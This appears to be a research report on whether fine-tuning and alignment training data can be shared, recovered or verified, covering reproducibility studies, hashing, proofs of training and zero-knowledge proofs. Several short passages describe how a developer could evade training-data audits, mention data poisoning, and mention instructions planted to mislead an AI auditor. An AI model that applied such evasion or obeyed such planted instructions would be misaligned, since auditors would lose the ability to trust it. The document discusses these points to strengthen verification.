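Authors who refuse to share data could be hiding mistakes. Gabelica (2021), in *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, notes that researchers may fear what a reanalysis would find, since they can lose funding or a permanent post after a retraction. This suspicion is hard to test because nobody else can check the unshared data for errors.

In 2011, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar compared reporting errors in psychology papers with and without shared data. Psychology articles usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value. The p-value can be recalculated from the other two, so a reader can check it without the data. Wicherts and colleagues checked 1,148 results in 49 papers whose authors they had previously asked for data. After adjustment for differences such as the number of results, papers with shared data had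 56 percent fewer inconsistencies. Seven of the 28 papers without shared data contained at least one error that changed whether a result was statistically significant, while none of the 21 with shared data did.

In *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main findings of the original analysis using data that Wicherts sent them on request. They then tried 32 reasonable ways of analysing the link between sharing and inconsistencies. Of these, 24 gave a statistically significant result, so the finding depended partly on the choice of method.

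The link between withholding data and errors in reported statistics largely disappeared in a bigger sample. Claesen and colleagues studied 286 psychology papers from 2012 whose authors had been asked for their data. The data were shared for 108 of those papers. The researchers used an automated tool to recalculate 3,175 p-values, then checked by hand the errors it flagged.

| Papers with an error that changed significance | Data shared | Data not shared |
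|---|---|---|
| Original study, 49 papers | 0 of 21 | 7 of 28 |
| Replication, 286 papers | 7 of 108 (6%) | 14 of 178 (8%) |

Papers with shared data had 17 percent fewer inconsistencies in the new sample, but the uncertainty range was from about 47 percent fewer to 31 percent more. The original estimate of 56 percent fewer lies outside that range. Only 7 of 96 alternative analyses found a significant link. Three large studies by Nuijten and colleagues (2017) also found no convincing link between data availability and fewer errors, though they looked at public data rather than responses to requests.

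The larger studies make a strong link unlikely, at least for this kind of error, but a modest one is still possible. The method can detect only mistakes that make the published numbers contradict each other. If a researcher drops inconvenient participants or codes a variable backwards, the p-value will still match the test statistic, and only someone with the data could find the problem.

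## Do machine-learning authors keep such promises, and does the comparison fit model hubs?

Machine-learning authors break many of these promises too. In the closest study, more than 30 percent of language-processing papers came without data, code or models that their authors had promised to release. Far more papers come with code than a decade ago, but this is a poor guide to whether alignment data is released, because the main study of the trend counts a paper as using open data even if the dataset is someone else's. Model hubs, like journals and conferences, offer weak incentives to keep promises and lack enforcement. However, the weights on hubs are already public, and many uploaders never promised any data.

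### Dead links and empty repositories

In *Shoulders of Giants*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) checked 430 papers that promised a dataset, source code, a language model or a tool. The papers dated from 2020 to 2023 and came from the ACL Anthology, the largest archive of language-processing research. The researchers followed every link and recorded a dead end if the paper gave no link, the link didn't work, or the repository didn't contain the promised item. They report that more than 30 percent of the papers they analysed broke their promise, but don't show how they calculated the figure.

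They used "promise" broadly. Their search terms included "released" and "github", so the sample includes authors who said their material was already public. The result is therefore more comparable to the studies of data declared public, where between one in six and four in five datasets were missing, than to the studies of data offered on request.

Dead ends were more common for data than for code, possibly because authors more often hosted data outside GitHub. GitHub hosted 153 of the 167 code releases that Ranathunga and colleagues recorded, but only 188 of the 272 datasets. Another 58 datasets were on miscellaneous sites, which may be more likely to disappear.

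The 30 percent figure could be too high or too low. The researchers clicked each link only once, so a temporary fault counted as a dead link. But they accepted any repository with relevant files, without checking that the files were complete or that the code ran. They also chose similar numbers of papers for well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. English and the six other best-resourced languages supplied only 75 of the 430 papers. Missing data was more common for languages with few resources, so the rate for English-language research alone may be lower.

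Authors' own reports aren't reliable either. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied the checklists authors complete when they submit a paper. Among accepted papers, 47.5 percent reported a link to code, but the researchers estimate that the true share might be 32.8 percent. If so, about three in ten of the "yes" answers were wrong. Some authors may have counted a promise to release code later as a "yes".

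Hicsonmez and colleagues write that reviewers sometimes count such promises in a paper's favour, although nobody checks later whether the authors kept them. They note that it is easy to find papers at leading conferences whose repositories still display "code coming soon" after a year or more.

Material can disappear even after someone has checked it. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) examined 177 papers on language models in software engineering and found expired links in nine of them, including two with an "Artifact Available" badge.

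### Rising code release, and a possible fall in 2025

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether machine learning is becoming more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS). Among papers with experiments, the share with both open code and an open dataset rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. The share with open code, whether or not the dataset was open, rose from 13 to 69 percent.

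Hicsonmez and colleagues report that code sharing fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied. Three of these (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) are also in the other study. The remaining two, CVPR and ICCV, are computer vision conferences.

The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they cover different years. Coakley and colleagues' data ends in 2024, before the reported fall. Both studies show an increase in the years they share. Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts imply that the share of papers with code rose from 38 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2024 at NeurIPS, and from 31 to 44 percent at ICML.

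The studies also measured different things. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having open code if its text linked to the code or said that it was available. They excluded promises of later release and offers to share code on request, but did not test the links. Hicsonmez and colleagues tried to download each repository and had a language model check whether it contained training or test code. By that measure, about 49 percent of the 2024 papers at the three conferences that both studies covered had code.

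Broken links don't explain the whole gap between 69 and 49 percent. Coakley and colleagues left out theoretical papers and accepted code in supplementary files, which the other method would miss. Empty repositories probably contributed too. Of the 5,564 repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded for those three conferences in 2024, about one in five had neither training nor test code. Some held only a short description, and others may have been datasets or tools that the language model misclassified as the paper's own code.

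Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, searched only the abstracts of papers at the same three conferences and found GitHub links in a much smaller share, 19.5 percent. A percentage for "papers with code" therefore means little unless the search method is reported with it.

The fall in 2025 is less clear than Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest. These shares come from their published counts, using the papers they managed to download:

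| Conference | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, previous edition | Training or test code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43.3% | 38.7% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| ICCV | 46.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 49.3% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| ICML | 40.5% | 39.4% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| NeurIPS | 47.2% | 36.4% | 51.0% | 49.3% |

The previous edition was in 2024, except for ICCV, which takes place every two years. Training code, which an outsider needs to reproduce fine-tuning, became less common at all five conferences. But the share of papers with either kind of code was flat at ICLR and slightly higher at ICML.

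The biggest falls in training code were at ICCV and NeurIPS, held in October and December 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected at least some of their data in January 2026, so authors at those two conferences had much less time to post their code. Some of the apparent decline may just be late releases. The NeurIPS drop also looks odd, and some of it may come from how the language model classified the repositories. In 2024, 85 percent of NeurIPS repositories with code had both training and test code, but in 2025 only 54 percent did, compared with 81 percent at ICLR that year.

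### Checklists and the longer trend

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and AAAI, IJCAI and ICML followed between 2021 and 2023. ICLR added an optional statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues compared trends before and after these changes for seven kinds of documentation at each conference, 35 trends in total. Only 15 became steeper, about what chance would produce. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 points a year afterwards. Only hardware descriptions improved faster at all five conferences after the changes.

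Openness was already increasing before the checklists were introduced, but they may have sustained an increase that would otherwise have slowed, since no share can rise by five points a year forever. The ICML data also cover only two years after its change, too few to establish a trend.

### Using public data is not releasing your own

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having an open dataset if it used at least one well-known public dataset or gave access to its own, so the 64 percent figure is not the share of authors who released their data. A team could train a model on private preference pairs and test it on a public benchmark, and its paper would still qualify. In 2014, 68 percent of papers already used an open dataset, and by 2024 the share was 91 percent.

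Two alignment papers from 2026 show why the distinction matters. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* reports that its code is not public but that all its source datasets are, including UltraFeedback. *ThinkSafe* also takes its prompts from public datasets, but its researchers had a model generate new training data from them. They report releasing that data along with their code and model adapters. Both papers would count as using open data, but *ThinkSafe* would still count if its researchers had kept the generated data private, leaving outsiders with the prompts but not the answers used to train the model.

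### Why code and data matter together

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64 percent of AI papers with experiments were reproducible in 2024, up from 28 percent in 2014. They applied success rates from an earlier study to their own counts, without rerunning any experiments. The 2024 estimate matches the 64 percent of papers with code and an open dataset only by coincidence.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues chose 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22.

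| Material available | Papers | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the researchers reproduced six of the seven papers with both code and data (86 percent) and five of the 15 with only data (33 percent). They had to write the code themselves for the data-only papers, so those attempts were partly replications in the sense used here.

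Code helped because 12 of the 22 papers were ambiguous about how the authors had implemented their method or experiment. Even untidy code can resolve such questions, and the researchers found that poorly documented or incomplete code did not make failure more likely.

Problems with data were harder to overcome. In five cases, the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, and all five attempts failed. So did all four attempts where the paper didn't explain how the authors had divided the data for training and testing.

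The samples are very small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 49 to 97 percent for papers with code and data and 15 to 58 percent for those with data only. If code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time. If only full successes count (five of seven against one of 15), that probability is below 1 percent, which is stronger evidence that sharing code helps.

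But "full success" was a generous label, because it meant that every experiment the researchers completed agreed with the paper. They completed all of the experiments for only three papers, and one of the full successes is based on a single experiment out of ten.

Coakley and colleagues' estimate for 2024 combines the two rates:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

Here 0.64 is the share of papers with open code and an open dataset, and 0.27 is the share with an open dataset only. The remaining 9 percent add nothing to the total. If only full successes count, the same calculation gives about 48 percent. The low ends of both confidence intervals give 35 percent, and the high ends give 78 percent.

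The method also assumes that success rates for famous papers from 2012 to 2016 apply to ordinary papers from 2024. Gundersen and colleagues had found the code and data they used, while Coakley and colleagues had only a statement or link in the text. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is highly uncertain. It supports the view that reproducibility has improved, but not a precise rate.

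A more recent test was much less successful. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined software engineering studies that used language models. Of 85 articles, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to use. Only five studies were fit for a full attempt at reproduction. The researchers partly reproduced two and failed with the other three. Providers can also change or withdraw commercial models, a difficulty the older papers didn't have.

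Neither study measures what happens when the code is public but the data is not, which would be the most useful comparison for unreleased alignment data. Gundersen and colleagues left such papers out because collecting new data was impractical. Their result shows the benefit of adding code when the data is already available, but for many fine-tuned models, outsiders would not have the data.

### Code and data in AI safety papers

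No study appears to have counted how often alignment fine-tuning papers come with their data. The closest, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), looked at papers from November 2022 to November 2024 on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination. It found accessible repositories for 27 of 31 papers that introduced a benchmark (87 percent) and for 168 of 382 other papers (44 percent).

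The 44 percent is close to the share of ICML papers with code in 2024, so safety researchers don't seem to be much more open than others. But the comparison is rough. Chu and colleagues took their papers from curated reading lists, which favour well-known work. They found repositories through a website that matches papers with code, so they would have missed any that the site didn't list.

Benchmark authors have an obvious reason to share, since nobody can use a benchmark without its questions. Even so, only 39 percent of the benchmarks ran without changes. Another 29 percent ran after the testers fixed problems such as mismatched software versions. Such fixes can also affect behavioural claims, because two testers who repair the same benchmark differently may get different refusal rates from the same model.

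Code is also often released without permission to reuse it. In a position paper calling for better software engineering in machine learning, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) examined repositories linked from conference papers. About half of those for ICML papers had a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let people view and copy a project on the site but not use it in other ways. For 2024, 39.2 percent had one of the two standard files that list the software needed to run the code.

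*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers should release datasets, checkpoints and evaluation code from the start, because a hidden error in safety work can be dangerous. It says the most worrying secrecy is increasingly among commercial developers. Conference papers provide only weak evidence on this point. Coakley and colleagues found no consistent difference between academic papers and those with an industry author across the seven kinds of documentation, although academic papers more often had open code. The most secretive companies may not submit papers about their best models.

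### Do these findings apply to model hubs?

Conference authors and model uploaders are most alike in their incentives, since authors get the publication and uploaders get the downloads whether or not the promised data ever appears. Conferences can also be lenient about missing material. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* quotes NeurIPS guidelines that bar reviewers from rejecting a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to its contribution.

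Sharing may earn authors more citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average, though better papers may be more likely to come with code. The reward for sharing training data on a model hub is probably smaller, because most people who download a model want to run it, and they can do that without the data.

Enforcement is weak at journals and weaker on model hubs. The journal that published the mindfulness trial refused to act when Nuijten reported a broken promise, but there was at least an editor to ask. No editor approves a model card, so someone who wants the missing data has to write to the uploader or start a public discussion, and the uploader can ignore both. Without editors, hubs also lack one way to increase data sharing, since Miske and colleagues obtained data much more often when the journal required it.

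The most important difference between clinical trials and model releases is that model weights are public. If researchers withhold trial data, readers can't examine the patients, but anyone can still test a released model. A broken promise to share training data therefore makes behavioural claims only slightly harder to check, but it makes causal claims and claims about the data's contents much harder to check.

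Many uploaders also never promised anything. In the four small model families that Han and Takahashi searched, 87 percent of derivatives had no documented dataset. Most of those cards may not mention releasing data at all, and silence is not a broken promise. Researchers are often silent too. In a separate sample, Ranathunga and colleagues checked papers that had produced something new. Of those at the main language-processing conferences, 44 percent had no statement about whether the new material would be released. An outsider who needs the data is left without it in either case, but silence and broken promises call for different remedies. A rule enforcing promises would not affect cards that contain none, and might encourage uploaders to promise less.

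Promises on a hub are easier to trace because the hub keeps earlier versions of a model card. A reader can often see when a promise appeared and whether the uploader later removed it. A published article also preserves its promise, but it doesn't show when the data became available. However, a hub's version history doesn't stop an uploader from deleting the whole repository.

These differences make it unsafe to apply any single rate from other fields to model cards. The 7 percent success rate for biomedical data requests is especially unsuitable, because it depended on authors answering an email, while an uploader can post a dataset for everyone at once. The 30 percent failure rate for language-processing papers is a better starting point, since the authors promised similar material, but only 19 of the 537 releases in that study were on Hugging Face. That rate is also probably too low for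 a card that says "dataset coming soon", because many of the papers already included a link.

Someone could measure the rate on hubs directly by searching model cards from a year or more ago for phrases such as "coming soon" and "will be released", then checking whether the data is there now. The saved versions would also show how long each uploader took. Deleted repositories would be missing from the count, so uploaders would probably look more reliable than they are.

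## Can training data be recovered, or its use proved, without publishing it?

Outsiders can extract useful pieces of alignment data from a model's weights, but they can't tell how much they have missed. A developer can, with almost no effort, publish a short digital fingerprint of the dataset that lets an auditor confirm later that the files haven't changed. Proving that the released weights came from those files is much harder. It is affordable for small fine-tunes in 2026, but the main published tests used models of at most 13 billion parameters and mostly covered training on fixed examples.

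### Sampling training examples from the model

Chat models use special markers to show where each message begins and ends. Developers usually introduce these markers during alignment training, so the model learns to associate them with alignment data. Barbero and colleagues used this association to extract training examples from OLMo 2. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter model a million times with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and each time it generated a question followed by an answer.

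OLMo 2 was a convenient target because its alignment data is public. The researchers looked only for the 939,000 supervised examples. They converted every sample and every training example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and found the closest training example for each sample. Two texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1. After reading pairs at different scores, the researchers counted 0.95 or more as a match.

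Barbero and colleagues used embeddings because comparing texts character by character missed obvious copies. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question but changed the wrong answers. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning but 0.70 for similarity in characters, below the usual cutoff of 0.9. They estimate that character matching finds at most a tenth of the extractable data. However, texts matched by embeddings may differ in numbers or wording, so a match shows that the training data contained something very similar, but not necessarily that exact text.

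The researchers report the share of the training set they recovered as a curve rather than a single percentage. The model was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from earlier training stages or that appeared in several versions. Unusual safety examples may therefore be among the hardest to recover, and a training set may contain few of them, as Apertus 1.5's supervised data does.

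To test whether the extracted text was useful, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 filtered samples. They compared it with a model that they had trained on the original data:

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
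| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| Average | 50.9 | 49.7 |

The average across the eight benchmarks fell by only 1.2 points, although instruction following fell by almost 16. The average drop could have been this small even if the researchers had not recovered most of the data, because questions and answers that a model invents can also be good training material. That is why developers so often train on a teacher model's output. None of the benchmarks measures refusals, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extracted data would reproduce a safety improvement.

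Every match score depended on having the real training set. If the dataset were hidden, an outsider would have a million plausible questions and answers but could not tell which ones the model had memorised. Fine-tuned models are harder to check because the parent model may have learned the same markers in its own alignment training. Sampling the parent in the same way would help, since text that only the fine-tuned model produces is more likely to come from the new data.

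Sampling is even weaker evidence that the training data lacked something. Suppose a developer claims to have used no test questions, and none appears in a million samples. The chance that any one sample contains a test question is probably below three in a million, but a model can be trained on a text and almost never output it. A test question in the samples would be evidence against the developer's claim, unless the parent model also outputs it.

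The method also works on some reinforcement learning data. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning model with public training prompts, reproduced some of them word for word, even though reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to imitate its prompts. The researchers also trained a Qwen model on 57,000 mathematics problems and sampled a replacement set of the same size from the trained model. They then trained another copy of the base model on the replacement set, and the two models performed similarly on four mathematics benchmarks. The researchers did not try to recover preference pairs.

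### Working backwards from the change in weights

Outsiders can also start from the difference between a model's weights and its parent's. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public text for passages that would push the parent's weights in the direction in which they actually moved. If g(x) is the update that training on passage x would cause, they looked for a set of passages that maximises

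Σ g(x) · (final weights − parent weights)

where the sum runs over the passages in the set. This requires the parent's weights and some knowledge of the training settings. To keep the search affordable, they calculated updates for the model's last layer only and added passages one at a time. They then trained the parent on 1,000 selected passages and compared the result with training on random passages and on the real data:

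| Test | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics), accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (topics), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (film reviews), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The web-text test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the other three tests used the much smaller GPT-2 medium.

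The selected passages worked well as substitutes, but in the Llama test they were hardly more like the real data than random passages were. The researchers measured their distance from the real data as 1.329, compared with 1.331 for the random set. The method can therefore find text that affects the model similarly, but reading that text is a poor way to learn what the developer used. The method also couldn't find refusals or preference pairs that a developer wrote specially for the fine-tune, because they wouldn't be in a public collection.

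### Testing for a particular text or theme

Outsiders may only want to know whether the developer trained on a particular text, such as a test question. The usual membership test measures how well the model predicts that text, since models tend to predict their training data unusually well. But models also predict common phrases well, and the text may already have been in the parent model's training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that membership tests can't reliably confirm or rule out that a model trained on a given record.

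Error rates vary with the model and the text, and even a low rate can produce many errors when someone checks a whole benchmark. A hypothetical test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unused texts would flag about 41 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions in a model that had seen none of them.

The general theme of a fine-tune with a narrow purpose is easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on narrow material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its parent on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first few words. For a model trained on the baking facts, they translated this difference into words that included "culinary".

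An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as an agent that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. These figures compare graded answers, so they don't show how often the method would give a false alarm. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. The researchers warn that models with such narrow training may be poor stand-ins for models with broad chat training, which many alignment claims concern.

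### Publishing a hash of the dataset

A developer can remove much of this guesswork by publishing a hash of the dataset. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string, and finding two files with the same string is practically impossible. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3.

Suppose a developer hashes a file of preference pairs and publishes the hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, on the model card on the day of release. A year later, an auditor receives the file under a confidentiality agreement and hashes it again. If the hashes match, the developer has not added, removed or edited any pairs since the release.

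A plain hash doesn't always keep the data secret. Anyone who suspects that a file contains only the word "hello" can hash that word and compare the result with the published hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and by revealing that number only to the auditor.

For a large dataset, the developer can hash each example, combine the hashes in pairs until one remains, and publish that final hash. To prove later that an example belongs to a set of 939,000, the developer reveals the example and about 20 other hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The rest of the data stays private. Hartford could use this method to commit to the labelled examples behind the ReAligned classifier without revealing any of them.

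An auditor with access to the full file can properly check claims about what the data contains, for instance by searching for test questions or reading supposed refusals to see whether they refuse. Comparing hashes cannot replace this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that even a slight change in wording produces a very different hash. So a search by hash would miss paraphrased and translated test questions, and the Apertus team found many translated ones in its own data.

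The developer still has to trust the auditor with the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system could examine sensitive material and release only its conclusion. The paper estimated in June 2025 that this was one to four years away. The AI system would need to resist jailbreaks, since a developer could plant instructions in the data to mislead it.

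Commitments are easy to make, but a dishonest developer could commit to a clean file and train on a different one. Developers also seem to have had little interest in proving what they trained on. According to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), they typically did not use verification tools and made general, unverifiable claims about training data in model cards, especially about fine-tuning.

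### Linking the dataset to the weights

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that a model's weights came from a declared dataset. In this method, called a proof of training data, the developer gives an auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints from the training run. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the paper proposes checks that take less.

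The developer has to calculate the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so changing one example changes the order of all of them. This makes it extremely hard to invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

The auditor then tests a small sample of the examples against the checkpoints. A model's advantage in predicting a text is usually greatest just after training on it, so its advantage on examples from the tenth part of the run should jump at the tenth checkpoint. If the weights changed suspiciously in some part of the run, the auditor retrains that part. Excluding this retraining, the checks take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them on models with up to 1 billion parameters.

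The auditor sees everything, so this kind of proof convinces only people whom the developer trusts with the data. The auditor also can't test for examples that the developer hasn't disclosed. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5 percent of the data in one part of a run. The memorisation test missed it, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few parts of the run could escape detection, and a developer might need only a small addition to change how a model refuses.

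The method also requires a fixed dataset, which rules out reinforcement learning and online DPO.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to catch undeclared data by recording every update as it happens. Their software stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with hashes of the data used. It also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. The records form a chain that would break if one were changed later.

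Recording slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent. In the team's tests, the system caught nearly all additions, removals and substitutions large enough to matter for data poisoning. It detected added data much better than the 2023 method did.

These were pretraining runs, which usually have far more updates than fine-tuning. That matters because repeating an update can expose false data only in that update. If the software selects each update independently, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share that it repeats:

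| False updates | Chance of detection, 1% repeated | Chance of detection, 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | over 99% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% |
| 500 | over 99% | over 99% |

A developer who secretly added extra refusals to ten updates would therefore probably go undetected at the 1 percent rate. A short fine-tune needs more frequent checks, but they would take little work because the run is short.

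Developers could also hide data by training on it before the recorded run begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who trains on a private dataset first and on the declared one afterwards. A simple defence for fine-tuning is to start the record from the weights of a public parent model, so that anyone can compare the starting weights with the parent's file on the hub.

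Liu and Sharma's system also lets outsiders check whether a particular text was in the training data without seeing the rest of the data. They can use it to check a claim that the data contained no test questions, but only for the exact wording of each question.

The main weakness of the fast version is that it runs on the developer's own computers. Its security depends on the developer being unable to alter or imitate a deliberately scrambled program. Anyone who did either could produce a false record that looked valid. Liu and Sharma's design also allows a cryptographic proof instead, but they chose the scrambled program for speed.

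### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data it uses. For fine-tuning, the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that each update follows from them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing a training example or trusting a program on the developer's computers.

The developer first has to express the training as exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Much of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets a checker verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, and the developer must reply with a formula that fits the previous answers. A false total has a negligible chance of passing every round. Checking a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, but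 the developer still has to process every term, so producing the proof takes far more computation than checking it.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, produced such proofs for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the parent's weights fixed and trains a small adapter. Each update used one training example. Proving an update on a single data-centre GPU took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the update itself.

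Such a proof is affordable for a very small fine-tune. The Aegis model used 500 examples. At the rate for a 3-billion-parameter model, which is larger than Aegis, proving one pass through them would take about 17 GPU-hours and cost $34 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price the Olmo 3 team used. Proving one pass through OLMo 2's 939,000 supervised examples at the 13-billion-parameter rate would take about 65,000 GPU-hours and cost $130,000. If the developer had to repeat the commitments for every update, both costs would at least double.

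Akgül and colleagues report only 17 to 31 seconds per update but, according to Xia and colleagues, don't report the size of their model. This makes the figure hard to compare with the others.

Reinforcement learning is harder to prove because the developer would also have to show that the model generated the answers and that the reward rule scored them correctly. Proofs of generation are getting faster. Xia and colleagues list one system that handles 86 tokens a minute for a 270-million-parameter model, and another, from a commercial vendor, that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Their survey gives no comparable speed for training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it is longer, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before.

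These proofs hide the data but not the training procedure, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is essentially part of the public proof. They would suit a developer who wants to keep a set of preference pairs private but is willing to publish the training code.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the whole training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. In their system, the developer instead commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The method could help an auditor examine a company that keeps its weights private. It adds little for an open-weight model, since anyone can run the test directly, and the proof doesn't cover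 which data the developer used.

### Trusted hardware

A less resource-intensive option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor designed so that even the computer's operator can't interfere with it. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside by its hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also signs hashes of a model's weights and private inputs. Outsiders can compare the input hashes with commitments that the owner published.

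That system runs finished models, but the same approach could work for fine-tuning. The chip could sign hashes of the parent's weights, the code, the dataset and the final weights. Anyone could then check that the final hash matched the file on the hub. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends attestation to fine-tuning for companies that pay someone else to train a model.

Anyone can check the chip's signature, but they have to trust the manufacturer and the design of the sealed environment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that most widely available environments are in ordinary processors, not GPUs, and that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. The paper's method keeps the checking program inside the sealed environment and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The program then repeats a random part of the GPU's work. This saves time,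 but the program can miss a false result in the part it doesn't repeat.

### Valid proofs of bad training data

A developer can produce a valid proof of training on a bad dataset. For example, someone who trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF could prove every update, even though many of its preferred answers are harmful. A certified test score can also mislead. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a model could pass an audit with over 99 percent accuracy but score below 30 percent on fresh data. An auditor still needs to read the training data and test the model on new prompts.

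Proofs also cover only the runs that a developer chooses to prove, so they wouldn't expose someone who trained several models and certified only the safest.

To support a causal claim, the developer would need to prove at least two training runs, one with the safety examples and one without. The developer could prove that the datasets differed only in those examples and release both sets of weights, so that outsiders could measure the difference in refusals. An auditor would still have to confirm that the safety examples were labelled correctly. With three seeds for each version, a 500-example fine-tune would need six proofs, costing about $200 in total, excluding commitments.

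## Would registries and journal or conference mandates make the claims checkable?

A public registry of fine-tuning runs could make causal claims much easier to check. It would show what a developer planned and whether the data released later matched the data they had registered. Clinical trial registries suggest that this would work well only if someone followed up on missing entries. About 30 percent of the trials that US law very probably requires to post results have not done so. Journals seem to get more usable data when they require authors to make it public than when they only ask for a statement about it. Machine-learning conferences mostly have rules about code, and those rules can't cover models uploaded without a paper.

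### What a clinical trial registry fixes in advance

A clinical trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before they know its results. An entry names the treatment, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome, which is the main measurement for judging whether the treatment works. Suppose a trial's primary outcome is depression, and the drug improves only sleep. The researchers can still report better sleep, but readers can see from the entry that it wasn't the main aim. Readers can also notice if a registered trial's results never appear.

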